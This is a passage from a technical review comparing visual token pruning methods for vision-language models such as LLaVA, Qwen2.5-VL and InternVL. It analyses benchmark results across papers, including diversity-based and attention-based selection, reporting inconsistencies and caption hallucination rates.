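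The case for FP-Prune therefore rests on its results. The table gives relative scores over eight benchmarks with 10% and 30% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe MMTok as choosing image tokens that together cover both all the image tokens and the words of the question.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, 10% | 30% | Qwen2.5-VL, 10% | 30% | InternVL3.5, 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | 85.7% | 93.5% | 82.9% | 93.6% | 77.9% | 90.8% |
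| MMTok | 89.2% | 95.6% | 80.6% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 85.2% |
| FP-Prune | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.9% | 94.8% | 82.4% | 94.9% |

FP-Prune leads throughout, mostly because it does better on questions about text in images. With 10% of the tokens kept, its TextVQA score is 5.8 to 8.5 points above that of the next best method on each model. This is likely because it first deletes the tokens most similar to the image as a whole, which is close to the preference for distinctive tokens that improved DivPrune.

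Zhao and colleagues also report that lower frame potential goes with higher scores in all nine combinations of model and budget, with an average correlation of −0.84. Each correlation covers only four methods, including FP-Prune, which minimizes frame potential by design.

### Covering the content and covering the picture

The same paper measures where the kept tokens lie, which few papers do. For InternVL3.5 with 10% of the tokens kept, Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the written text's area in TextVQA images is covered by the kept tokens' patches. OTPrune, another method in the comparison, tries to give the kept tokens the same distribution as the full set.

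| Method | Text area covered | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP-Prune | 50.8% | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| DivPrune | 40.7% | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| OTPrune | 23.2% | 21.6 | 57.9 |
| MMTok | 14.9% | 34.2 | 58.9 |

Like LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL3.5 encodes tiles plus a smaller copy of the image, so each spot is covered by two tokens, one from a tile and one from the copy. A random 10% of the tokens would therefore cover about 19% of any region. The two diversity methods cover more than twice that share of the text. MMTok covers less text than random selection would, even though it takes the question into account.

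We would expect this from the street scene, where selecting for diversity takes a disproportionate number of tokens from the sign, while methods that represent the typical token take no more than the sign's small share of the image. On GQA's questions about objects, the order reverses and MMTok comes first.

The area of text covered doesn't fully explain TextVQA scores. OTPrune covers more text than MMTok but scores 12.5 points lower. Covering only part of a word may be of little use, and the gap between the diversity methods widens when we count only the pieces of text that have at least half their area covered. FP-Prune reaches that level for 51% of the pieces and DivPrune for 35%.

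For answering questions, spreading tokens evenly over the picture is a weaker aim than either of the others. In the random-selection tests described earlier, pooling represented every part of the image but did slightly worse than random selection with 64 tokens. A good semantic selection is deliberately uneven. In Zhu and colleagues' example images, their coverage method keeps few tokens in sky, grass and road and many on people, vehicles and signs. Spatial coverage matters more for locating objects, where the kept tokens serve as reference points.

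### Coverage without importance

MMTok does better than DivPrune on the LLaVA models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, Wen, Lee and Choi measured 96.3% for MMTok and 94.8% for DivPrune over eleven benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-VL with 10% of the tokens, they found that DivPrune did better, with 85.1% against MMTok's 83.2%, which agrees with the FP-Prune comparison. Since MMTok also uses the question, its lead on LLaVA doesn't show that coverage is a better aim than diversity. A cleaner test has to leave out the question and every other importance score.

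Zhu and colleagues tested plain facility location with their adjusted similarities on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 64 tokens. It scored 54.9 on TextVQA and 85.5 on POPE. DivPrune scored 54.5 and 85.5 in the same paper, so coverage and diversity are practically tied. The result depends on representing each token by its single closest match among the kept tokens. When they instead used the square root of each token's total similarity to all kept tokens, which lets many weak matches substitute for a close one, TextVQA fell to 45.0 and POPE to 64.6.

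ACPruner, by Li and colleagues, provides a second test. It measures coverage by attention inside the vision encoder. If patch *i* pays much attention to patch *j*, then *i*'s token has absorbed some of *j*'s content and can partly stand in for it. The method works as follows:

1. Give each token *j* a weight *w*(*j*). In LLaVA models, 60% of it comes from [CLS] attention and 40% from the token's similarity to the closest noun in the question.
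2. Set *c*(*i*, *j*) to the attention from *i* to *j*, averaged over all layers and heads of the encoder.
3. Greedily add the token that most increases the sum over all *j* of *w*(*j*) × max *c*(*i*, *j*), with *i* in *S*.

This kind of coverage, unlike similarity, has a direction, because *i* can draw on *j* without *j* drawing on *i*. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ACPruner kept 98.2% of the unpruned model's score across nine benchmarks, versus 95.6% for DivPrune and 94.6% for FasterVLM.

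The ablation used 128 tokens and five benchmarks (ScienceQA and the four below). It did not include DivPrune, but DivPrune's relative score can be calculated from results elsewhere in the paper.

| Rule | MME | GQA | POPE | TextVQA | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPruner | 1,812 | 59.8 | 87.2 | 57.6 | 98.9% |
| DivPrune | 1,752 | 59.2 | 86.9 | 56.0 | 97.3% |
| ACPruner with similarity instead of attention | 1,749 | 59.0 | 86.8 | 53.1 | 96.0% |
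| Top-*k* by ACPruner's weights | 1,780 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 53.3 | 95.5% |
| ACPruner without weights | 1,700 | 59.3 | 86.3 | 50.9 | 94.8% |
| Random | 1,701 | 57.7 | 81.6 | 33.0 | 87.0% |

Without weights, coverage scores lower overall than DivPrune and slightly lower than top-*k* ranking. It beats top-*k* ranking on GQA and POPE but loses on MME and TextVQA. The last column overstates its lead over random selection, because random selection's TextVQA score is below the 41.4 that the model gets with no image, which suggests a problem with that run. Without TextVQA, the relative scores are 97.5% for DivPrune, 96.6% for unweighted coverage and 94.6% for random selection.

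Li and colleagues compute the weights by passing the [CLS] attention scores through a softmax. These scores average less than 0.002, so the softmax should make the weights almost equal. Yet removing the weights lowers the relative score by 2.4 points, so the implementation presumably rescales the attention scores first.

The similarity-based version of ACPruner gets 53.1 on TextVQA with 128 tokens, less than Zhu and colleagues' unweighted coverage gets with 64. The choice of vectors used to measure similarity could explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues' full method fell from 55.6 to 48.3 on TextVQA and from 86.1 to 81.5 on POPE when they measured similarity on the encoder's output instead of the projector's.

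#### A proof against diversity alone

Li and colleagues also prove that a rule based only on the differences between tokens can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best weighted coverage. With *k* + 1 tokens and a budget of *k*, the rule must drop one. If each token covers only itself and the dropped token carries all the weight, the selection scores zero, while any set that includes that token scores 1. The factor of two for farthest-first selection still holds, because it concerns the covering radius and treats all tokens as equally important.

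The proof also supports coverage less than it seems to, because unweighted coverage fails in the same example. All sets of *k* tokens cover equally many tokens, and the rule doesn't account for which one matters. A parallel proof against importance scores relies on scores that differ from the weights in the objective. Ranking by those weights would keep the one token that matters.

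## Do the gains hold against better importance scores and in other models?

DivPrune's largest reported gains are over FastV, whose importance score favours the bottom of the image and often does worse than random selection. Beating FastV therefore shows little about importance scores in general. [CLS] attention is a harder baseline to beat because it doesn't share this bias.

Three methods use it in different ways. FasterVLM only ranks tokens, while VisionZip also merges those it would otherwise drop. VisPruner, by Zhang and colleagues, fills part of the budget with the highest-ranked tokens. From the remaining tokens, it repeatedly drops those most similar to others until just enough are left to fill the budget. Only FasterVLM therefore tests ranking alone, and VisPruner already includes a diversity rule.

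### How good is [CLS] attention on its own?

When Zhang and colleagues kept 64 tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, selecting them by [CLS] attention instead of at random improved TextVQA by 5% but POPE by only 1.5%. Adding VisPruner's diverse tokens improved TextVQA by a further 2.3% and POPE by a further 3.6%. In the test described earlier, DivPrune alone scored 13 points higher than random selection on POPE.

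On GQA, keeping the image tokens that receive the most [CLS] attention is hardly better than keeping random ones. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 55.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the 64 top-ranked tokens. In another of the paper's experiments, the model scored 55.2 with 64 random tokens and 38.7, barely more than with no image, without the 512 tokens that receive the most attention. The encoder's attention therefore reliably identifies tokens that are nearly useless for these questions, but selecting only the top-ranked tokens gains little from this, probably because neighbouring patches of one object rank high together.

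Song and colleagues also compared [CLS] attention with CDPruner's diversity rule. With 64 tokens, the diversity rule led on GQA (58.7 to 55.6) and VQAv2 (75.4 to 73.2), a large set of everyday questions about photographs. The two were practically level on MMBench (61.2 and 61.3) and TextVQA (51.7 and 52.1). CDPruner's rule also uses the question, so these results overstate the benefit of diversity alone. In the ACPruner results given earlier, where neither method used the question, DivPrune led FasterVLM by only one point at this budget, whereas it leads FastV by 20 points or more in some tables.

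### Equal budgets on LLaVA models

Zhu and colleagues list several of these methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B over eight benchmarks, and Song and colleagues do so over nine. The table gives the methods' relative scores.

| Method | Zhu, 128 tokens | 64 | 32 | Song, 128 tokens | 64 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 91.7% | 72.4% | – | 84.2% | 72.4% | – |
| DART | 95.4% | 91.6% | 87.4% | – | – | – |
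| VisionZip | 96.5% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| VisPruner | – | – | – | 98.6% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| DivPrune | 96.6% | 94.0% | 90.6% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

With 64 tokens, DivPrune leads VisionZip in one paper and trails it in the other, although the underlying scores are almost the same. The rankings differ because only the second paper includes MM-Vet, on which VisionZip scores 31.7 and DivPrune 28.1. MM-Vet has 218 questions, so that gap is about eight questions. Without MM-Vet, DivPrune also leads in the second paper, by 93.8% to 93.0%.

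DivPrune's lead at 64 tokens depends just as much on a single benchmark. In the first paper, it scores 85.5 on POPE, against 77.0 for VisionZip. Across the other seven benchmarks, VisionZip is slightly ahead, at 93.5% to 92.9%. The two methods seem about equal at this budget.

At 32 tokens, DivPrune leads in both papers, and in the first it would still lead by 89.8% to 88.1% if POPE were excluded. VisPruner clearly leads DivPrune at 128 tokens but falls just behind it at 32.

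DART does worse than VisionZip at 128 and 64 tokens and slightly better at 32, so its large lead over FastV doesn't extend to VisionZip, which uses [CLS] attention. DART also normally uses more computation than VisionZip when both keep the same number of tokens, because it prunes inside the language model.

The same change of order appears on LLaVA-NeXT. These are the relative scores from Zhu and colleagues for two sizes of the model.

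| Method | 7B, 640 tokens | 320 | 160 | 13B, 640 tokens | 320 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 94.9% | 78.2% | – | 96.4% | 85.6% | – |
| DART | 98.3% | 95.7% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 95.4% | 92.1% |
| VisionZip | 99.3% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| DivPrune | 98.6% | 96.5% | 93.4% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 94.4% |

VisionZip is best with 640 tokens and DivPrune with 320 or 160, probably because importance ranking selects tokens from the main objects first and reaches the rest of the picture only when the budget is large. With 160 tokens on the 7B model, DivPrune leads VisionZip on six of the eight benchmarks, all but TextVQA and ScienceQA, so POPE alone doesn't account for the advantage of diversity.

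### Qwen2.5-VL gives conflicting results

All the models discussed so far are versions of LLaVA with a CLIP encoder. Three papers compare FastV and DivPrune on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a different encoder, and their results differ on which method is better.

The third is *UniPruneBench*, a benchmark from *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) that tests ten pruning methods on three model families with the same software. The table gives each method's score relative to the unpruned model. In the first two papers, the methods keep 512, 256 or 128 of 1,296 tokens. In the third, the number of tokens varies by image, and the methods keep 33%, 22% or 11% of them.

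| Paper | Method | Largest budget | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | FastV | 97.0% | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| | DivPrune | 96.3% | 91.3% | 82.9% |
| Song and colleagues | FastV | 99.1% | 96.1% | 87.3% |
| | DivPrune | 98.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | FastV | 81.5% | 76.5% | 63.5% |
| | DivPrune | 86.3% | 83.3% | 76.3% |

The choice of benchmarks explains some of this. With 128 tokens in the first paper, DivPrune scores higher than FastV on POPE (81.8 to 75.8) but lower on ChartQA (52.5 to 54.3) and OCRVQA (57.8 to 62.7), which asks about the text on book covers. The second paper uses only four benchmarks, and two of them are the English and Chinese versions of MMBench, where DivPrune leads by about five points.

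In both papers, FastV's widest lead is in a column of scores that one of them has probably mislabeled. Zhu and colleagues report FastV scores of 84.1, 81.5 and 73.8 on VQAv2, and Song and colleagues report the same three scores on TextVQA. If the scores are for TextVQA, FastV's three widest leads in Zhu and colleagues' paper are all on questions about text.

Resolution may explain why FastV does so much worse in the third paper. Qwen2.5-VL normally produces one token for each 28 × 28 pixels, so a 640 × 480-pixel photograph gives about 390 tokens, and keeping 11 per cent leaves 43. Zhu and colleagues instead fix every image at 1,008 × 1,008 pixels and keep 128 tokens, three times as many for the same photograph. On LLaVA models, FastV's results fall fastest when the budget is very small, and the same may be true on Qwen2.5-VL.

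The comparison may also favour FastV because it uses more computation. If FastV keeps 128 tokens after the second of the model's 28 layers, it still processes all 1,296 in the first two. Summed over all layers, it then processes 65% more image tokens than DivPrune, which could easily explain a one-point lead.

### What changes between models, the rule or the opponent?

Peng and colleagues ran random selection both before the language model and after its second layer, so we can separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of where a method prunes. The table splits DivPrune's lead over FastV into three steps. Each row gives the first selection's lead over the second, in points of average score with 11% of the tokens kept.

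| Comparison | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DivPrune over random selection, both before the language model | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| Random selection before the language model over random selection after layer 2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Random selection over FastV, both after layer 2 | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| DivPrune over FastV, in total | +8.9 | +1.8 |

DivPrune's lead over random selection is about the same in both models. FastV does much worse than random selection on Qwen2.5-VL and somewhat better on InternVL3, so more than half of DivPrune's lead over FastV on Qwen2.5-VL comes from FastV falling below random selection. Where the tokens are pruned makes little difference to the average when the same number are kept. It made more difference in the DivPrune paper, which matched total computation instead.

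However, pruning location has a large effect on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures, that is not visible in the average. Qwen2.5-VL scores 45.3 with random selection before the language model and 31.9 with random selection after layer 2. DivPrune, which prunes before the model, scores 47.9, while DART and FastV, which prune inside it, score 33.9 and 30.3. The difference between DivPrune and DART on this benchmark is therefore mostly due to where they prune.

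Processing the full image for two layers adds little time in these tests. On InternVL3-8B, all of MME took 491 seconds with random selection before the language model and 481 seconds with random selection inside it. DivPrune took 469 seconds, FastV took 497, and the model without pruning took 761.

#### Do merged tokens leave less to gain?

Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 both merge neighbouring patches before the language model, which should remove some duplication and so reduce the benefit of a diversity rule. The results only partly support this. The next table gives DivPrune's lead over random selection, in points, on the three benchmarks that the DivPrune paper shares with UniPruneBench. All the models keep about a tenth of their tokens.

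| Model | MMBench | POPE | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +6.5 | +13.2 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.8 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +9.0 | +2.6 | +5.0 |

DivPrune's average lead is 7.1 points on LLaVA-1.5, 3.9 on Qwen2.5-VL and 5.5 on InternVL3. It shrinks mainly because of POPE. On InternVL3, even random selection scores 86.3 on POPE, against 90.3 without pruning, so no rule can gain much. On the other two benchmarks, DivPrune's lead is at least as large as on LLaVA-1.5, except on MMBench with Qwen2.5-VL. Diversity is therefore still useful despite merging.

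Losing a token also seems to lower scores more after merging, though the choice of benchmarks exaggerates the effect. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DivPrune keeps 94.0% of the unpruned model's score on LLaVA-1.5 and 82.9% on Qwen2.5-VL at nearly the same rate of pruning. On POPE alone, it keeps 99.5% and 95.9%. Much of the remaining gap comes from harder benchmarks used only for Qwen2.5-VL, such as ChartQA, where DivPrune keeps 61%.

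#### Does text reverse the order?

In UniPruneBench, pruning hurts text reading the most. On OCRBench, Qwen2.5-VL scores 78.3 with all its image tokens. With 11% of them, it scores 40.8 under DivPrune, 37.7 under DART, 31.7 under random selection before the language model and 18.9 under FastV. Even with a third of the tokens, it scores 13 points lower under DivPrune than with all of them.

Here the diversity methods do far better than FastV, whereas the first paper found the opposite on OCRVQA. So the amount of text in a benchmark can't by itself explain why FastV does well in some tests on Qwen2.5-VL. Reading a book title in large letters, spread over many tokens of an enlarged image, is also different from reading the varied and often small text in OCRBench.

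### Random selection in UniPruneBench

Peng and colleagues call random selection a surprisingly strong baseline. On Qwen2.5-VL, keeping a random 11% of the image tokens before the language model gives an average score of 50.1. This is higher than FastV (44.0), FitPrune (39.7) and G-Prune (44.8), which passes importance scores between similar tokens to find representative ones. Only DART (51.0) and DivPrune (52.9) score higher than random selection. On InternVL3-8B, random selection beats only FitPrune when the same share of tokens is kept.

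No method is best in every setting. On InternVL3, G-Prune has the highest average when a third of the tokens are kept, 70.4 against DivPrune's 69.5, although the paper's text describes DivPrune as best at every budget. The paper's table also lists the unpruned model's average as 70.0, which would make G-Prune better than no pruning, but the unpruned model's individual scores average 72.2.

The evidence for random selection is weaker on LLaVA-1.5, where the paper reports that random selection beats six of eight methods at the two larger budgets. Several methods score very poorly on the Chinese version of MMBench while doing well on the English version. One method scores 59.5 in English and 9.0 in Chinese, compared with 63.6 and 43.5 for the unpruned model. Both versions use the same images, so missing image content can't be the main cause. The model probably gave answers in a form that the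 scoring software didn't recognise, which lowers the affected methods' averages.

The Qwen2.5-VL results with a third of the tokens kept also probably contain a copying error. Six of the ten scores listed for random selection before the language model are identical to G-Prune's. The results for smaller budgets don't have this problem.

### Other models

The gap between DivPrune and FastV widens with heavier pruning on LLaVA-Video-7B, which takes 64 frames of 169 tokens each. *Script* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four sets of video questions. With 64 tokens per frame, DivPrune kept 96.3% of the unpruned model's score and FastV kept 95.8%. With 32 tokens they kept 93.3% and 88.0%, and with 16 they kept 89.0% and 78.5%.

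Attention from the vision encoder also works in other model designs, at least when combined with diversity. Zhang and colleagues compared VisPruner with FastV on three older models.

| Model | Tokens kept | FastV | VisPruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 128 of 256 | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| InternVL-Chat-13B | 144 of 576 | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| CogVLM-17B | 123 of 1,225 | 80.2% | 91.0% |

Qwen-VL is unusual because its 256 image tokens don't stand for fixed patches. A small trained network collects information from the whole image into them. VisPruner therefore combines the encoder's attention to each patch with the network's attention from each token to the patches. Its lead over FastV on Qwen-VL is small, but few tokens were pruned in that comparison.

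On video with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Song and colleagues found no clear winner between VisPruner and CDPruner. When both methods kept 627 of 6,272 tokens, VisPruner scored 57.0 on MVBench, a test of understanding actions and events, and CDPruner scored 54.4. With 314 tokens, CDPruner led 55.8 to 54.2. CDPruner scored higher with half as many tokens, which suggests that gaps of one or two points on this test are mostly noise.

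### One method, several scores

Published results for the same method can differ by more than the gap between competing methods. The table shows POPE scores for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which scores between 86 and 87 without pruning.

| Paper | FastV, 320 tokens | VisionZip, 320 | VisionZip, 160 | DivPrune, 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 71.7 | 75.0 | 59.4 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 49.5 | 82.3 | 74.9 | 80.0 |
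| Yang and colleagues, *Script* | 72.5 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 81.1 |

For FastV, the likely cause is that the papers count the token budget differently. FastV processes all 2,880 tokens in the first two of 32 layers. If it keeps 320 after that, the average over all layers is 480. For the average to be 320, it can keep only about 149 after layer 2. The score of 49.5 fits the second way of counting, because Zhang and colleagues report 51.7 for FastV with 160 tokens. FastV cannot average 160, because the first two layers alone bring the average to 180, and Zhu and colleagues list no FastV result at that budget. They do list a result for DART, which normally prunes at the same depth, so they seem to have counted the two methods' budgets differently.

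*Script* reports two different POPE scores for FastV in what should be the same setting. Its main results give 72.5 with 320 tokens, while its efficiency comparison gives 49.5.

The method of counting can't explain everything. FastV's reported POPE scores with 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 35.5 (Zhu and colleagues) to 75.3 (*Script*), a wider gap than the one between the two results compared at the start. Part of the spread may come from POPE's usual measure, the F1 score, which depends on how readily a model answers "yes". Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 67 and one that always answers "no" scores 0, although both are right half of the time. A small change in the prompt or the software could change how often a badly pruned model answers "yes".

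Some of the reported scores probably come from earlier publications rather than new runs, so agreement between papers isn't always independent confirmation. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues and Song and colleagues list identical DivPrune scores on seven of their eight shared benchmarks. Song and colleagues' FastV scores match those in the VisPruner paper on every shared benchmark except MME, where they match Zhu and colleagues' scores.

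Such differences are large enough to change which method comes first. In *Script*, VisionZip beats DivPrune by 93.5% to 93.1% with 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Script* reports a score of 39.2 for DivPrune on the Chinese version of MMBench, while the other two papers report 52.3. With the higher figure, DivPrune would lead by 95.2% to 93.5%.

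## For which images and questions does each rule work better?

How the methods rank depends on the benchmark as well as the paper. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, ran FastV, DART and DivPrune on ten benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5-7B and found no overall winner. DivPrune did best on several benchmarks and FastV on some of the others. Baek and colleagues attribute such reversals to the images, arguing that attention ranking suits simple images, where a few patches hold most of the content, and that diversity suits complex images, where the content is scattered.

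### Measuring complexity

Baek and colleagues use two measures of complexity. Attention entropy describes how widely the [CLS] token spreads its attention. If *p*ᵢ is the share that goes to patch *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy of the attention is 0 when one patch receives all the attention and log 576 = 6.36 when all 576 patches receive the same amount. The average over MME's images is 4.80, the value for attention spread evenly over about 120 patches.

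Effective rank describes how many dimensions the token vectors use. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values *σ*ᵢ, which measure how far the set extends along each of several perpendicular directions. With *q*ᵢ = *σ*ᵢ / Σ*σ*ⱼ,

effective rank = exp(−Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ)

In the beach photograph, the dog's right cheek and the ball have perpendicular vectors of equal length, so both singular values are 5 and the effective rank is 2. The two cheeks give singular values of 7 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.46. The ball and the sand also give 1.46, because effective rank, like the determinant, treats opposite vectors as duplicates. This does little harm in LLaVA-1.5, where opposite vectors are rare.

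Across MME's images, the effective rank of all 576 tokens ranges from 44 to 147 and averages 95. Its correlation with attention entropy is 0.63. Computing the effective rank takes about 3% of the model's running time.

The same measure can be applied to the tokens a method keeps. These are the averages for 64 tokens on POPE:

| Method | Effective rank of kept tokens |
|---|---|
| DivPrune | 21.84 |
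| VisPruner | 14.35 |
| VisionZip | 14.02 |
| PruMerge+ | 10.91 |

Neither VisPruner nor PruMerge+, a version of PruMerge that also samples tokens from across the picture, comes close to DivPrune in effective rank. In a separate experiment, plain attention ranking gave an effective rank of 14.40, so VisPruner's diverse tokens add no diversity by this measure. They still seem to help, since VisPruner scores 80.4 on POPE and FasterVLM 77.4. Effective rank apparently doesn't capture everything that makes a selection useful.

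### Simple and complex images

Baek and colleagues compared attention-based and diversity-based selection on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens. The table sorts eight tasks by the effective rank of their images. All except ScienceQA and POPE belong to MME.

| Task | Attention entropy | Effective rank | Attention-based | Diversity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | 4.39 | 49 | 100 | 80 |
| Calculation | 4.47 | 58 | 55 | 40 |
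| ScienceQA | 4.45 | 74 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| OCR (reading text) | 4.61 | 78 | 140 | 130 |
| Counting | 4.82 | 102 | 120 | 140 |
| Scene recognition | 4.86 | 103 | 157 | 168 |
| POPE | 4.87 | 106 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
| Position | 4.90 | 109 | 105 | 111 |

Selecting tokens by attention works better on every task with an effective rank below 80, and selecting for diversity works better on every task above 100. One likely reason is that ranking by attention tends to keep clusters of similar tokens, because similar tokens receive increasingly similar attention in the deeper layers of a vision encoder (*When Attention Collapses*, 2026). A cluster on the only object in a picture does little harm, but in a crowded scene it leaves other objects out.

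This pattern is less certain than it looks, because the table includes only six of MME's 14 tasks and some of them are very small. MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each image and adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct, for a maximum of 200. The OCR, calculation and translation tasks have 20 images each, so a single answer can be worth 7.5 points, and two answers could account for attention's lead on OCR. On calculation, both methods score below the 75 points that guessing would earn on average. Scene recognition has 200 images, so an 11-point lead on that task requires a difference of about 15 answers.

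ScienceQA is larger, but attention's lead on it isn't stable. In another table in the same paper, FasterVLM scores 69.0 and DivPrune 68.0 with 64 tokens, which is half the gap. With 128 tokens, DivPrune is ahead by 0.1. Only POPE shows a large, clear difference. So the evidence that diversity helps on complex images is much stronger than the evidence that attention helps on simple ones.

The questions also differ between the simple and complex images. Three of the four simple-image tasks depend on text or numbers in the picture, while the complex-image tasks ask about objects and scenes. DivPrune tends to break words into fragments, which would hurt it on reading tasks even against a plain background. Baek and colleagues did not ask both types of question about the same images, which would separate the effect of the question type from that of the image.

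The examples of failure suggest that where the evidence is matters more than how complex the image is. The model miscounts many similar objects scattered over a plain image when the selected tokens are concentrated on high-attention patches, and it misses details when the tokens are spread widely over a cluttered image but the answer depends on one small area.

### Adapting the rule to each image

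Baek and colleagues used their finding to mix the two approaches, choosing a larger share of tokens by attention for images with lower effective rank. They applied this rule to a combination of FasterVLM and DivPrune with 64 tokens.

| Selection | GQA | ScienceQA | POPE | MME | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FasterVLM | 55.0 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 1,665 | 91.9% |
| DivPrune | 57.5 | 68.0 | 85.5 | 1,615 | 94.3% |
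| Fixed mixture | 56.8 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 1,681 | 94.1% |
| Adaptive mixture | 57.2 | 68.9 | 83.5 | 1,690 | 94.9% |

The fixed mixture is no better than DivPrune alone, and the adaptive one is 0.6 points better. The control inverts the rule, so complex images receive more attention-ranked tokens. Both versions were tested on VisPruner and BAT, an older method that also combines importance with diversity.

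| Method | Tokens | Inverted rule | Original method | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPruner | 128 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| VisPruner | 64 | 91.8% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| BAT | 128 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| BAT | 64 | 92.0% | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The inverted rule lowers the average every time, so it's unlikely that the adaptive rule works only because it changes the mixture. However, the control doesn't show that the gain comes from adapting to individual images. Most POPE images are complex, so the adaptive rule gives POPE more diverse tokens overall, and any method that did so would probably score higher there. With VisPruner at 64 tokens, POPE accounts for about three quarters of the inverted rule's loss. MME is a fairer test because it contains both simple and complex images. In all four comparisons on MME, the adaptive rule raised the score, by 9 to 45 points on totals of about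 1,700, and the inverted rule lowered it. Shuffling the mixtures among the images of a single benchmark would be a more direct test.

#### One threshold or many

Baek and colleagues' method, AgilePruner, ranks tokens by [CLS] attention. It keeps the highest-ranked token, discards every other token within a certain cosine distance of it, and repeats this with the highest-ranked token left. A larger distance produces a more diverse set. The researchers first tried several fixed distances on MME, dividing its tasks into those with complex images and those with simple ones.

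| Distance | Effective rank (POPE) | POPE | MME, complex | MME, simple | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.40 | 77.5 | 1,362 | 309 | 69.1 |
| 0.05 | 17.81 | 79.1 | 1,368 | 307 | 68.9 |
| 0.10 | 18.94 | 81.5 | 1,379 | 292 | 68.2 |
| 0.20 | 20.43 | 85.3 | 1,381 | 284 | 68.7 |
| 0.25 | 20.49 | 86.1 | 1,380 | 290 | 68.5 |

Only the distance changes from row to row, so these results isolate the effect of diversity better than a comparison of separate methods would. More diversity raises the POPE score by nearly 9 points and the score on MME's complex tasks by about 1%, but it lowers the score on MME's simple tasks by about 6% and the ScienceQA score by half a point.

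The full method sets the distance separately for each token. For the *i*-th token in the attention ranking, it is

*τ*ᵢ = *i* × 0.01 × (effective rank of the image / average effective rank)

up to a maximum. In an average image, the top-ranked token removes others within 0.01 and the tenth removes others within 0.10. An image with half the average effective rank halves these distances, so more near-duplicates of high-attention tokens survive.

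With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5-7B, AgilePruner keeps 96.8% of the unpruned score over nine benchmarks, compared with 95.1% for VisPruner and 95.0% for DivPrune. But a fixed distance of 0.25 may do just as well, averaging 96.2% over POPE, MME and ScienceQA, compared with 96.0% for AgilePruner. AgilePruner scores 33 points higher on MME and 2 points lower on POPE. These comparisons with the fixed distance assume that its test also used 64 tokens, which it probably did, because the scores at distance 0 match FasterVLM's with 64 tokens.

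At 128 tokens, AgilePruner and VisPruner both reach 98.0%, and DivPrune reaches 97.3%. DivPrune's figure is probably too low, because four of its nine scores are identical to those in the 64-token row. One of the four is its POPE score of 85.5, which another table in the paper gives as 87.0.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 256 tokens, AgilePruner scores 92.1% overall and DivPrune 90.7%, but the whole lead comes from MME's reasoning tasks, where AgilePruner scores 630 and DivPrune 542. DivPrune is slightly ahead on TextVQA, ChartQA and OCRBench, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selecting tokens by attention works better when a question requires reading text.

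### Invented objects in captions

CHAIR tests image captions by comparing the objects they mention with those that people have marked in the image. It can show what a model adds unprompted when it describes a picture, which question benchmarks don't. Baek and colleagues used it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens. In the table, recall is the percentage of marked objects that the captions mention.

| Method | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Recall | Words per caption |
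|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 51.0% | 13.9% | 78.7% | 101 |
| FasterVLM | 45.4% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 94 |
| PruMerge+ | 45.2% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 91 |
| VisPruner | 49.8% | 15.0% | 72.6% | 97 |
| AgilePruner | 52.2% | 15.9% | 75.7% | 99 |
| DivPrune | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 101 |

DivPrune's captions mention more of the real objects than FasterVLM's, but more of DivPrune's captions also include an invented object. Every percentage in the first column is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that the test used 500 captions. In a test of that size, chance could explain part of the 6-point gap between DivPrune and the unpruned model, but it is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between DivPrune and FasterVLM.

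The second column supports a weaker conclusion than Baek and colleagues' claim that attention-based selection suppresses hallucination, the usual term for such inventions. Of the objects that FasterVLM's captions mention, 13.5% are invented, almost the same share as without pruning, so its captions contain fewer inventions mainly because they mention fewer objects. Captions from PruMerge+ and VisPruner have a larger share of invented objects than the unpruned model's. DivPrune does make the model less accurate, since its captions are as long as the unpruned model's and 18% of the objects in them are invented. This is possibly because DivPrune often keeps one patch of an object without its neighbours, which may be enough to suggest an object but not to identify it.

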